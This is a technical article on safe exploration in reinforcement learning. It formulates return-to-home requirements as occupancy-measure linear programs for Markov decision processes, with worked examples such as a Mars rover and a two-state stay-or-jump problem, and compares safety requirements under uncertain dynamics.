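# Occupancy-Measure Linear Programs for Exploration That Must Preserve a Way Back

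## Traps, return paths and occupancy measures

In reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error), safe exploration means exploring an unfamiliar environment without doing irreversible damage. One way to make this aim precise is to choose a home state and require that the agent remain able to return to it. The agent then needs an outbound policy for exploring and a return policy to follow home once it is recalled. If the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions, a linear program can find the best outbound policy that meets the requirement. Otherwise, a tractable program can only approximate the requirement, and it matters a great deal whether the approximation is too strict or too lenient.

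### A rover that can go down but not up

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a rover with the limits of NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which is stable on a slope of 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. They divided a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars into squares 20 metres across. The rover could move from one square to the next only if the ground rose by no more than 5 degrees or fell by no more than 45. It could therefore drive into a crater with 20-degree walls but could not get back out.

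A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for problems of this kind. It has a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the moves), and a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

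A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in the Mars simulation, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting gives the same expected total reward as leaving rewards undiscounted and stopping the process with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, an interpretation that matters for recall.

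A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which no policy leads home. If a rover cannot climb out of a crater, the crater floor is a trap when home is on the rim, but not when home is on the floor. Whether a state is a trap therefore depends on the choice of home as well as on the terrain. A rover can also collect reward for years inside a trap, such as a wide plain below a cliff it cannot climb.

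### Why exploration theory assumes traps away

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP "ergodic" if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Such an MDP is called "communicating" in much of the literature. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, cite a stricter textbook definition of "ergodic", which requires every deterministic policy to produce a single recurrent class of states. They focus mainly on a third meaning, that the average over one very long run equals the average over many runs. Below, "ergodic" has Moldovan and Abbeel's meaning.

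Exploration algorithms need the property because they learn by trying things. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) bound regret in terms of the diameter $D$ of an MDP. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The diameter is the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most $D$ steps on average. With $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, their algorithm has total regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in the worst case.

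Both expressions grow with $D$ because an agent that has to test everything must make the trip back after a mistake. As long as $D$ is finite, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. A single trap makes $D$ infinite, and the upper bound then no longer limits the regret. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that when the diameter is infinite, no efficient learning algorithm can hold its regret to logarithmic growth without prior knowledge. Theorists still find it useful to assume that the process is communicating, and therefore that $D$ is finite, as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

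*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without assuming that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can ask for help. Some theories avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, since all actions there are equivalent.

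Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every computable environment, a much wider class than MDPs. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it cannot destroy itself.

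The Mars simulation shows the same failure on a small scale. A common way to make an agent explore is to give it a bonus for unfamiliar transitions, and in Moldovan and Abbeel's version the bonus grows with how much unknown terrain a move would reveal. A rover that followed this bonus without a return constraint promptly got stuck in a crater. Its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell by 3,214, compared with 7,680 for a rover that had to keep a 0.98 probability of return. The constraint improved exploration in this case because a stuck rover soon runs out of new terrain to observe.

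### Counting visits

To impose such a constraint with a linear program, one changes the unknowns. The program's variables are expected visit counts, from which the policy follows afterwards. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, where a visit at step $t$ counts only as $\gamma^t$:

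$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, p_t(s,a).$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, at step $t$, the agent is in state $s$ and chooses action $a$. An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers will not do, because the agent can only leave a state as often as it has arrived there. If $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the counts must satisfy, for every state,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a'), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.$$

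The left side is the total visits to $s$. The right side adds up the visits that start in $s$ and those that arrive from a state-action pair one discounted step earlier. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, call this equation the discounted flow-conservation constraint, and Syed and colleagues call it the Bellman flow constraint.

Getting a policy back takes one division, of the visits to the pair by the visits to its state:

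$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

Syed and colleagues prove that every $x$ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy that this formula gives, and that every policy that depends only on the current state has an occupancy measure that satisfies those constraints. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) show in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, so allowing memory adds no new occupancy measures.

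The formula becomes zero divided by zero in any state the agent never visits. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that any action will do in such a state because it is unreachable. That is true in the model, but if the model may be wrong, it seems wiser to use the return policy in those states than to leave whatever the code produces.

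The counts above sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, while Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1. Anyone who copies a threshold from one convention into the other without rescaling it is off by a factor of 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

Occupancy measures are useful because they make expected totals linear. Every visit to $(s,a)$ earns the same expected reward $r(s,a)$, so the expected discounted total is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, where $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of visits. The same total is not linear in $\pi$, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the set defined by the flow constraints as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are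 the deterministic policies. A linear objective over this polytope always has an optimum at a corner.

### Adding a constraint

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others above or below set limits. In occupancy terms, each limit is one more linear inequality:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_i \ \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

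Here $c_i$ is the cost of a visit that counts toward the $i$-th limit, $d_i$. If the dynamics are known, a minimum probability of getting home can be written as the same kind of constraint, with the inequality reversed.

In a small example, a rover starts on a crater's rim with $\gamma = 0.9$, so its expected discounted visits sum to 10 across all states. On the rim it can survey, which keeps it there, or descend. On the floor it can only roam. Each step on the floor earns a reward of 1, and a constraint caps expected discounted visits to the floor at 5. The program's optimal solution uses all 5 floor visits, and the flow constraints then require 0.56 visits to "descend" and 4.44 to "survey". Dividing 0.56 by the 5 visits to the rim gives a policy that descends from the rim with probability one ninth at each step.

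That policy is random, which an ordinary MDP would never require. The cap cuts through the polytope and creates a new corner between two deterministic policies. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. Tercan and Ozay stress that under constraints the optimal policy can also depend on the starting distribution, so a rover that replans from a new square must solve a new program.

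The occupancy measure does not determine the probability that the rover ends up in the crater. Suppose the rover instead tosses a biased coin once, at the start, descending immediately with probability 5/9 and otherwise staying on the rim forever. Its occupancy measure is exactly the same (0.56, 4.44 and 5), so both policies satisfy the same constraints on $x$. But the rover eventually ends up in the crater with probability 1 under the one-ninth policy and only 5/9 under the single toss. Laroche and colleagues make the general point that equal occupancy measures do not imply equal distributions over whole runs.

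### When the dynamics are uncertain

So far we have assumed that $P$ is known, but an explorer doesn't know it. Moldovan and Abbeel give the explorer a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition models. In their simplest test, the rover crosses a grid in which each unseen square has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and it can climb at most one level at a time. Whether a move succeeds depends on the heights of both squares, so one unseen height affects every move into and out of its square. The unknown entries of $P$ are therefore correlated. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safe exploration usually depends on such correlations, because the agent has to learn about a dangerous move before making it.

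The mean model is the single MDP whose transition probabilities are the belief's averages. It provides the one transition table that a linear program needs, but it can badly misrepresent whether a rover can return. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with probability one half each. In the mean model, every attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. Under the original belief, there is a one-half probability that the rover stays at the bottom forever.

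The mean model can also underestimate the chance of getting home. Suppose the way home crosses two ledges that are either both sound or both rotten, again with equal odds, and a rotten ledge drops the rover into a pit. The true chance of getting home is one half, but the mean model treats the ledges as independent and gives one quarter.

### Outer or inner

Authors tend to call any tractable substitute for a hard constraint a "relaxation", but two kinds need to be distinguished here. An outer relaxation admits every outbound policy that meets the requirement, and possibly some that violate it. An inner approximation admits only policies that meet the requirement, though perhaps not all of them. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) also calls an inner approximation a "safe approximation". *Chance-Constrained Optimization for Non-Linear Network Flow Problems*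 (2018), which studies constraints that must hold with high probability, builds an outer relaxation by overestimating that probability, and recommends looking for inner approximations when security is the priority.

Research on learning in constrained MDPs has examples of both. The optimistic program in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses low estimates of cost and allows any transition model consistent with the data. With high probability, its feasible set contains every policy that satisfies the true constraint, including the best one, but the policy it selects may break the constraint during learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) instead inflates the cost estimates and picks policies from a "pessimistically safe" set. Early on, that set can be empty, and the agent must then use a policy already known to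 be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's program for the return requirement is also of the inner kind, since it replaces an intractable constraint with a stricter, tractable one.

If an outer relaxation has no solution, no safe policy exists, but a policy that solves it may still be unsafe. A solution to an inner approximation is safe by construction, though the lack of one may only mean that the approximation was too strict. Anyone who builds or judges such a program should therefore first check whether it is an outer relaxation, an inner approximation or neither. Replacing the belief with the mean model, without correction, gives a program that is neither, because it accepts the persistent rover at the bottom of the slope and underrates the one at the ledges.

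## Writing the linear program when the dynamics are known

If the transition probabilities are known, the return requirement can be imposed exactly. Solving two planning problems in sequence gives the best outbound policy that meets it. The first finds the highest probability of getting home from each state. The second is a constrained MDP that treats those probabilities as constants. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same two steps for uncertain dynamics, with an added penalty for model error. Setting that penalty to zero gives the program below.

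### Step one: the way home

Let $v^*(s)$ be the highest return probability that any return policy achieves from state $s$. It satisfies

$$v^*(\text{home}) = 1, \qquad v^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \quad \text{for every other } s.$$

Moldovan and Abbeel turn this into an ordinary MDP by giving a reward of 1 at home and ending the process there. The total reward is then 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the return probability. If the process continued after the agent reached home, the total would count its visits there.

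These equations have many solutions. For a trap that the agent cannot leave, the second equation reduces to $v^* = v^*$, which any number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one. Value iteration, which applies the equations repeatedly, converges to it if every state except home starts at zero. A linear program also finds it by minimising $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to $v(\text{home}) = 1$, $v \ge 0$ and $v(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$ for every other state and every action.

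Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is to discount the return probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a guaranteed ten-step walk home would count as a return probability of only 0.35. The second is to break ties between maximising actions arbitrarily. If waiting leaves the rover where it is, waiting preserves $v^*$ just as well as walking home does, but a return policy that picks "wait" never arrives. A safe rule is to work backwards from home, giving each state a maximising action that has some chance of leading to home or to a state that already has an action.

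### Step two: recall at a random time

Suppose the agent is recalled with probability $1-\gamma$ before each step, including the first. The recall time $T$ then has a geometric distribution, $\Pr(T=t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Moldovan and Abbeel call it exponential, which is the continuous-time counterpart. On average, recall comes after $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 9 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 999 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

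At recall the agent is in some state $S_T$ and switches to the best return policy. Averaging over the recall time gives its chance of getting home:

$$\mathbb{E}[v^*(S_T)] = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t \sum_{s,a} p_t(s,a)\, v^*(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, v^*(s).$$

The definition of the occupancy measure $x$ already includes the weights $\gamma^t$, so only the factor $1-\gamma$ remains. The derivation assumes that recall is independent of what happens during the run, so it would fail for a rover whose operators recall it because it has started to slip.

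The full program for the outbound policy is therefore

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow constraints and} \quad (1-\gamma)\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,v^*(s) \ge \delta,$$

where $r$ includes any bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Dividing visits to each pair by visits to its state recovers the outbound policy, as before.

Solving for the return policy first loses nothing. The return policy has no effect on the exploration reward, and it enters the constraint only through the return probabilities. Those probabilities have non-negative weights $x(s,a)$, so raising any of them can only help. One return policy also achieves the maximum from every state at once. Any outbound policy that meets the constraint with some other return policy therefore still meets it with this one. A program that kept both policies as unknowns would have to multiply $x$ by $v$, and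 it would no longer be linear. (When the dynamics are uncertain, the best way home may differ from one possible model to the next.)

In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel write out a more general program of this kind, which maximises one expected total while keeping another above a bound. They list the problem as tractable when the "rewards" are known. This must be a slip for "transitions", because they state in the previous item that the problem stays hard when only the transitions are ambiguous.

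The return constraint adds little computation time. On the 50 by 100 grid of Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, planning took 1.62 seconds per step without the constraint. Planning with it, treating the mean model as the true dynamics, took 2.55 seconds.

### Stay or jump

The smallest interesting example has two states, home and a trap. At home the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1, or "jump", which gives a reward of 3 and moves it to the trap, where it stays forever and receives a reward of 3 per step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.9$.

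Step one is immediate: $v^*(\text{home}) = 1$ and $v^*(\text{trap}) = 0$. Step two has three unknowns, the discounted numbers of stays, jumps and steps in the trap:

$$x_{\text{stay}} + x_{\text{jump}} = 1 + 0.9\,x_{\text{stay}}, \qquad x_{\text{trap}} = 0.9\,x_{\text{jump}} + 0.9\,x_{\text{trap}}, \qquad 0.1\,(x_{\text{stay}} + x_{\text{jump}}) \ge 0.9.$$

The second equation gives $x_{\text{trap}} = 9\,x_{\text{jump}}$. Using both equations, the total reward $x_{\text{stay}} + 3x_{\text{jump}} + 3x_{\text{trap}}$ simplifies to $10 + 20\,x_{\text{jump}}$, so the best solution has as many jumps as the constraint allows. The visits sum to 10, and the constraint requires at least 9 of them to be at home. That leaves 1 for the trap, so $x_{\text{jump}} = 1/9$ and $x_{\text{stay}} = 80/9$. The resulting policy jumps with probability $(1/9)/9 = 1/81$ on each visit to home and has an expected reward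 of 12.22.

The return probability at recall is exactly 0.9, which is easy to check directly. The agent is still at home after $t$ steps with probability $(80/81)^t$, and

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} 0.1 \times 0.9^t \times (80/81)^t = \frac{0.1}{1 - 72/81} = 0.9.$$

But $(80/81)^t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so if no recall comes, the agent eventually ends up in the trap with probability 1. The chance that it is there is about 50% after 56 steps and 99.8% after 500. The constraint applies only at the moment of recall, which comes after 9 steps on average, so it does not limit what happens in a run that nobody interrupts.

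| Policy | Return probability at recall | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 10 |
| Jump with probability 1/81 at each step | 0.9 | 12.22 |
| Stay 21 times, then jump | 0.9015 | 12.19 |
| Jump at once | 0.1 | 30 |

An agent that jumps immediately still scores 0.1, because one recall in ten comes before the first step. For the same reason, any safety level up to $1-\gamma$ does not restrict an agent that starts at home.

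### Why the best policy randomises

As in the crater example, the constraint puts the optimum between two deterministic policies. Here they are "always stay", with a return probability of 1, and "jump at once", with a return probability of 0.1. We still need to explain why the optimum's return probability is exactly 0.9.

The appendix of *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an optimal policy for a constrained MDP meets the constraint with equality if every policy that maximises reward without the constraint would violate it. Suppose an optimal policy met the constraint with room to spare. Because the flow constraints are linear, blending its occupancy measure with a small share of the unconstrained optimum's gives the occupancy measure of another policy. That policy earns more reward and, if the share is small enough, still meets the constraint,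 so the original policy was not optimal. In the stay-or-jump example, the optimum is a blend of eight ninths "always stay" and one ninth "jump at once".

The same fact matters when a Lagrange multiplier replaces the constraint. Many safe reinforcement learning methods adjust such a multiplier during training, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe. Here the multiplier $\lambda$ would add $\lambda(1-\gamma)v^*(s)$ to the reward for each visit. At $\lambda = 22.2$, staying forever and jumping at once are both worth 32.2. Above that value the best policy never jumps, and below it the best policy jumps immediately. No multiplier makes the 1/81 policy the only optimal one, so a solver that returns one deterministic policy per multiplier will miss it. The multiplier is still useful because it gives the tradeoff between the constraint and the reward, which falls by 0.22 for each extra percentage point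 of $\delta$.

Randomising can also make exploration inefficient. Moldovan and Abbeel found that their stochastic policies sometimes wandered, so they chose, from the actions with positive probability, the one that scored best on safety. In this example their rule would always choose "stay", which raises the return probability to 1 but gives up the whole gain from jumping. A deterministic policy that tracks the time step can stay 21 times and then jump, which meets the constraint and loses only 0.3% of the optimal reward.

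When the recall time is fixed in advance, the policy must depend on the time step, so the program needs a separate set of variables for each step, $d_t(s,a)$, the probability of being in $s$ and choosing $a$ at step $t$. The flow constraints link each step to the next. For a recall at step $N$, the return constraint applies only to that step: $\sum_{s,a} d_N(s,a)\,v^*(s) \ge \delta$. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) sets out this finite-horizon form without the return constraint. It proves that a solution within $\epsilon$ of the program's optimum gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, so stopping the solver slightly early does little harm.

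With recall after exactly ten steps and no discounting, the optimal stay-or-jump policy instead jumps with probability 0.1 at the first step and never at later steps, because an early jump earns the most reward and lowers the probability of return no more than a late one does.

### When the agent has to visit home as well

So far the agent has only needed to be able to return home if recalled, but some missions require it to return. In Xuan and Wang's example, a fleet of drones must return to base for inspection and charging, although their operators may accept some risk of losing one. The problem is then to maximise the probability of reaching one set of states while keeping the probability of reaching another above a threshold, without discounting.

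In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove that if the agent stops at the first target it reaches, a randomised memoryless policy can achieve the same probabilities of reaching the targets as any policy with memory. They also prove that a linear program over expected visit counts finds such a memoryless policy. Without discounting, those counts can be infinite, so the method first deletes every state from which no target is reachable.

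The problem changes when the agent can pass through one target and continue to the other. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, reach a goal as often as possible. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability.

- From the first, it can go to the goal, which it can never leave, or try for the checkpoint. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1, and whether or not it succeeds, the agent ends up back at the start.
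- From the second, it can go to the goal or to a checkpoint, and it can leave neither.

From the first start state, the best policy tries for the checkpoint until it succeeds and then goes to the goal, so it reaches both with certainty. From the second, it chooses the goal with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and a checkpoint with probability 0.9.

A memoryless policy cannot do this, because it must behave the same way before and after the checkpoint. Suppose it heads for the goal with probability 0.01 each time it is in the first start state. It then reaches the checkpoint first in only 91% of the runs that begin there. To make up the shortfall, it must head for the goal less often in the second start state, which lowers its overall chance of reaching the goal to 0.554. Lowering 0.01 to 0.001 raises this chance to 0.595, but the agent then makes about 1,000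 decisions in the first start state before heading for the goal, compared with 11 under the best policy. Memoryless policies can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 but never reach it.

Xuan and Wang consider policies that follow one memoryless policy until they reach either target and then switch to whichever memoryless policy gives the best chance of reaching the other. They prove that for every policy, some switching policy of this kind does at least as well on both probabilities.

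The proof first replaces whatever the original policy does after reaching one target with the best route to the other, which cannot lower either probability. It then redirects any run that would continue forever without reaching a target, so that all expected visit counts before the first target is reached are finite. Dividing each state-action count by the total count for its state gives a memoryless policy with the same counts.

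The linear program needs variables only for visits before the switch. When the agent enters one target, the program credits it with the highest probability of reaching the other, computed in advance. This probability plays the same role as $v^*$ in the return program, except that the agent's arrival triggers the switch. In the example, under the solution, the agent makes an expected 5 tries for the checkpoint from the first start state (10 in each run that begins there), which gives the optimal value of 0.6.

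Xuan and Wang note that the standard theory of constrained MDPs does not cover this case because it relies on discounting or on a single set of absorbing targets. Etessami and colleagues had already shown that problems with non-absorbing targets can be solved in polynomial time by policies with memory. The newer result adds a simple, explicit form for the optimal policy.

Xuan and Wang also tested the method on a 4 by 5 grid with barriers that end the run, where the agent had to trade one task off against the other. The constraint could be met up to a threshold of 0.64 and made no difference below about 0.21. Between those values, the policy before the switch randomised in only one cell, and changing the threshold changed only the probabilities in that cell. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds.

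### Long-run averages and disconnected visits

It is tempting to remove the discount factor from the return program as well. A designer who expects the agent to run indefinitely might prefer to constrain the share of time that it spends at home or in states with a good way back. In an average-reward program, $x(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. The shares sum to 1 and satisfy

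$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The starting distribution no longer appears in the program, so a solution may not match the behavior of the policy computed from it. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-jump example must spend at least 90% of its time at home. Assigning 0.9 to "stay", 0 to "jump" and 0.1 to the trap is feasible, with an average reward of 1.2. The balance equations hold because nothing flows between home and the trap. But the policy obtained by division never jumps, so it spends all its time at home and earns an average reward of 1.

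A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. In the solution above, home and the trap are separate recurrent classes. The balance equations allow any split of time between them, but the actual split depends on where the agent starts and how it moves before entering one of them.

Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, trace the problem to Kallenberg's 1983 work. The program he studied has a second set of variables, $y$, for movement before the agent settles, and these restore the link to the starting distribution. In the stay-or-jump example, they would give 0.1 expected jumps. But the usual formula for the policy uses $y$ only in states where $x$ is zero. At home $x$ is positive, so the formula leaves out the jumps and the mismatch remains.

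The mismatch can also break a constraint. In one of Atia and colleagues' examples, the agent can move freely between two states, starts in either with equal probability, and earns the same reward for staying in either. In one optimal solution of the program, the agent spends one third of its time in the first state and two thirds in the second. But the resulting policy stays wherever it starts, so the actual split is half and half. If a constraint required the agent to spend at least 60% of its time in the second state, the program's solution would satisfy it but the policy would violate it.

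Atia and colleagues measured the effect on a larger grid. The agent starts on a big frozen island and can cross to either of two small ones, but cannot return. It had to spend at least 25% of its time, averaged across runs, at the log piles of each small island. The solution to Kallenberg's program gave exactly 25% for the first island, but the agent following the resulting policy averaged 17%.

A discounted program did no better on these long-run shares. Even with $\gamma = 0.9999$, its policy spent 18% and 15% of its time at the two sets of log piles. The 1/81 policy is an extreme case of this gap between discounted and long-run visits, since 90% of its discounted visits are to home but it spends no time there in the long run.

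They fix this by keeping the visits connected. They first find the terminal components of the MDP, which are groups of states that the agent can never leave and in which it can reach any state from any other. The simplest fix gives every action in these components a small positive share of the agent's time, but this forces the agent to take useless actions.

A less wasteful version adds flow constraints. An artificial flow starts at one chosen state in each component. It can use only transitions that the policy makes, and can carry no more than the policy's own traffic on them. Every other state in the component must take in more flow than it passes on, which is possible only if every state is reachable from the chosen one. A second set of constraints does the same with the transitions reversed, which ensures that the chosen state is also reachable from every other state. Atia and colleagues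 prove that the policy's long-run shares then equal the program's $x$, and that the policy is optimal among those that keep all the states in each component reachable from one another. Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so in practice the flow in must exceed the flow out by at least a small fixed margin.

They also give an algorithm that starts without these constraints, checks whether the visits are connected, and adds a constraint only where it finds a gap. In theory it may need exponentially many rounds, but it needed few in their tests. On the frozen islands, all three methods met every constraint. The reward, the share of time spent fishing, was 35.5% with every action forced, 36.1% with flow constraints and 36.2% with the algorithm. Kallenberg's program also computed 36.2%, but its policy achieved 32.8%.

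If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can instead make a random choice at the start. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the controller picks a recurrent class with the right probability, steers into it and stays there. The shares are then correct on average across runs, although each run settles in a single class. This also works in the stay-or-jump example because the agent starts at home, from which it can reach every state. Jumping at once with probability 0.1, and otherwise staying forever, gives the 90% share and the average reward of 1.2.

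The connectivity constraints have a serious limitation for an agent that must keep a way back. Atia and colleagues set the long-run share of time spent in every state outside the terminal components to zero. In the stay-or-jump example, home is outside them because "jump" leads out and nothing leads back. Their programs would therefore have no solution in which the agent spends 90% of its time at home, even though an agent that always stays spends all its time there. A designer could make home a terminal component by deleting "jump" beforehand, but that also removes the choice the program was meant to evaluate.

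## Stating the requirement when the dynamics are uncertain

When the agent knows the dynamics, each state has one best return probability, which the program can treat as a constant. When the agent has only a belief over possible models, the return probability varies by model, and a designer can combine these probabilities into a requirement in several ways. Some of the resulting requirements are much weaker than they look, and the sensible ones are all computationally hard in general.

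### What "δ-safe" means

For Moldovan and Abbeel, an outbound policy $\pi_o$ is δ-safe, given a home state $s_0$ and a recall time $T$, if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^P_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^P_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

The innermost term, $B_{s_0}$, equals 1 if the agent reaches home at least once, and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the agent's state when it is recalled, under the return policy $\pi_r$ in the model $P$. The next expectation averages over $S_T$ when the agent starts at home and follows $\pi_o$ in the same model. The outermost expectation, $\mathbb{E}_\beta$, averages over the models in the belief $\beta$.

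Because "there is a $\pi_r$" comes before $\mathbb{E}_\beta$, the designer has to choose a single return policy for all the models before knowing which one is true. The same $P$ appears in both inner expectations, so the formula accounts for the possibility that the models in which a rover slides into a crater most easily are also the ones in which it can't climb out.

Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe a δ-safe policy as one that could be stopped "at any time T" and still return with probability δ. Their formula is weaker because it also averages over $T$, so return can be very unlikely after a late recall, as it is for the policy that jumps with probability 1/81.

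The requirement also sets no deadline for returning home. If the belief contains only ergodic models, every outbound policy is δ-safe for every δ, because an agent that chooses actions at random forever will reach home with probability 1 in each model. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also require return within a fixed number of steps. They allow δ below 1 because most physical systems have some small chance of breaking after an unlucky sequence of events.

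They write $\pi_r$ as a function of the current state alone, so it can't use what the agent observed on the way out. Their algorithm partly compensates by updating the belief and replanning after every step.

### Six requirements and how they are related

Let $r_P$ be the return probability at recall in model $P$, which is everything to the right of $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ in the definition. We can compare the alternatives using one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid tests. A rover can move east, but its way home then crosses a square it has not yet seen. The square has five equally likely heights, one of which blocks the way, and a failed climb leaves the rover where it was. Suppose recall comes after the rover has moved east.

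| Requirement | Condition | Rover after moving east |
|---|---|---|
| Certain return in every model | $r_P = 1$ for every $P$ | Not met |
| Probability at least δ in every model | $\min_P r_P \ge \delta$ | Minimum is 0 |
| Probability at least δ in most models | $\Pr_\beta(r_P \ge \delta) \ge 1-\epsilon$ | Met if ε is at least 0.2 |
| δ-safety | $\mathbb{E}_\beta[r_P] \ge \delta$ | Average is 0.8 |
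| A separate return policy for each model | $\mathbb{E}_\beta[\max_{\pi_r} r_P] \ge \delta$ | Average is 0.8 |
| Return in the mean model $\bar P$ | $r_{\bar P} \ge \delta$ | Probability is 1 |

As on the slope that is either always or never climbable, the mean model gives 1 because it counts each new attempt as another chance.

Certain return in every model implies return with probability at least δ in every model, which implies both δ-safety and the "most models" requirement. The "most models" requirement implies safety at the lower level $(1-\epsilon)\delta$, because if the agent returns with probability at least δ in a share $1-\epsilon$ of the models, the average return probability is at least $(1-\epsilon)\delta$. δ-safety implies the version with separate return policies, because choosing the best return policy for each model can only raise the average.

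None of these implications holds in reverse unless δ = 1. An average of 0.98 could mean a 2% chance of failure in every model, or certain return in models that make up 98% of the belief and no way back in the rest. Being 1-safe is the same as certain return in every model to which the belief gives nonzero probability, because probabilities can only average to 1 if all of them are 1.

Return in the mean model has no such relation to the others. As the two ledges showed, the mean model can also give too low a return probability, and it can do so even if return is certain in every model. Suppose there are two equally likely models. A current carries the rover to the east bank of a river in one and to the west bank in the other. In each model, the bank where the rover lands has a ramp home, and the other bank has a pit. The rover always gets home in both models, but the mean model mixes the landing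 places and the ramps independently, so it gives a return probability of one half.

A designer can impose the "most models" requirement by choosing a set of models that holds at least $1-\epsilon$ of the belief and requiring a probability of at least δ in every model in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the corresponding result for sets estimated from data. If the set contains the true model with some probability, then with at least that probability, the policy that is best in the worst case does at least as well in the true model as in its worst case over the set. The method is stricter than necessary because the designer has to choose which models to leave out before seeing which ones make the requirement hard to meet.

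### Three tempting definitions

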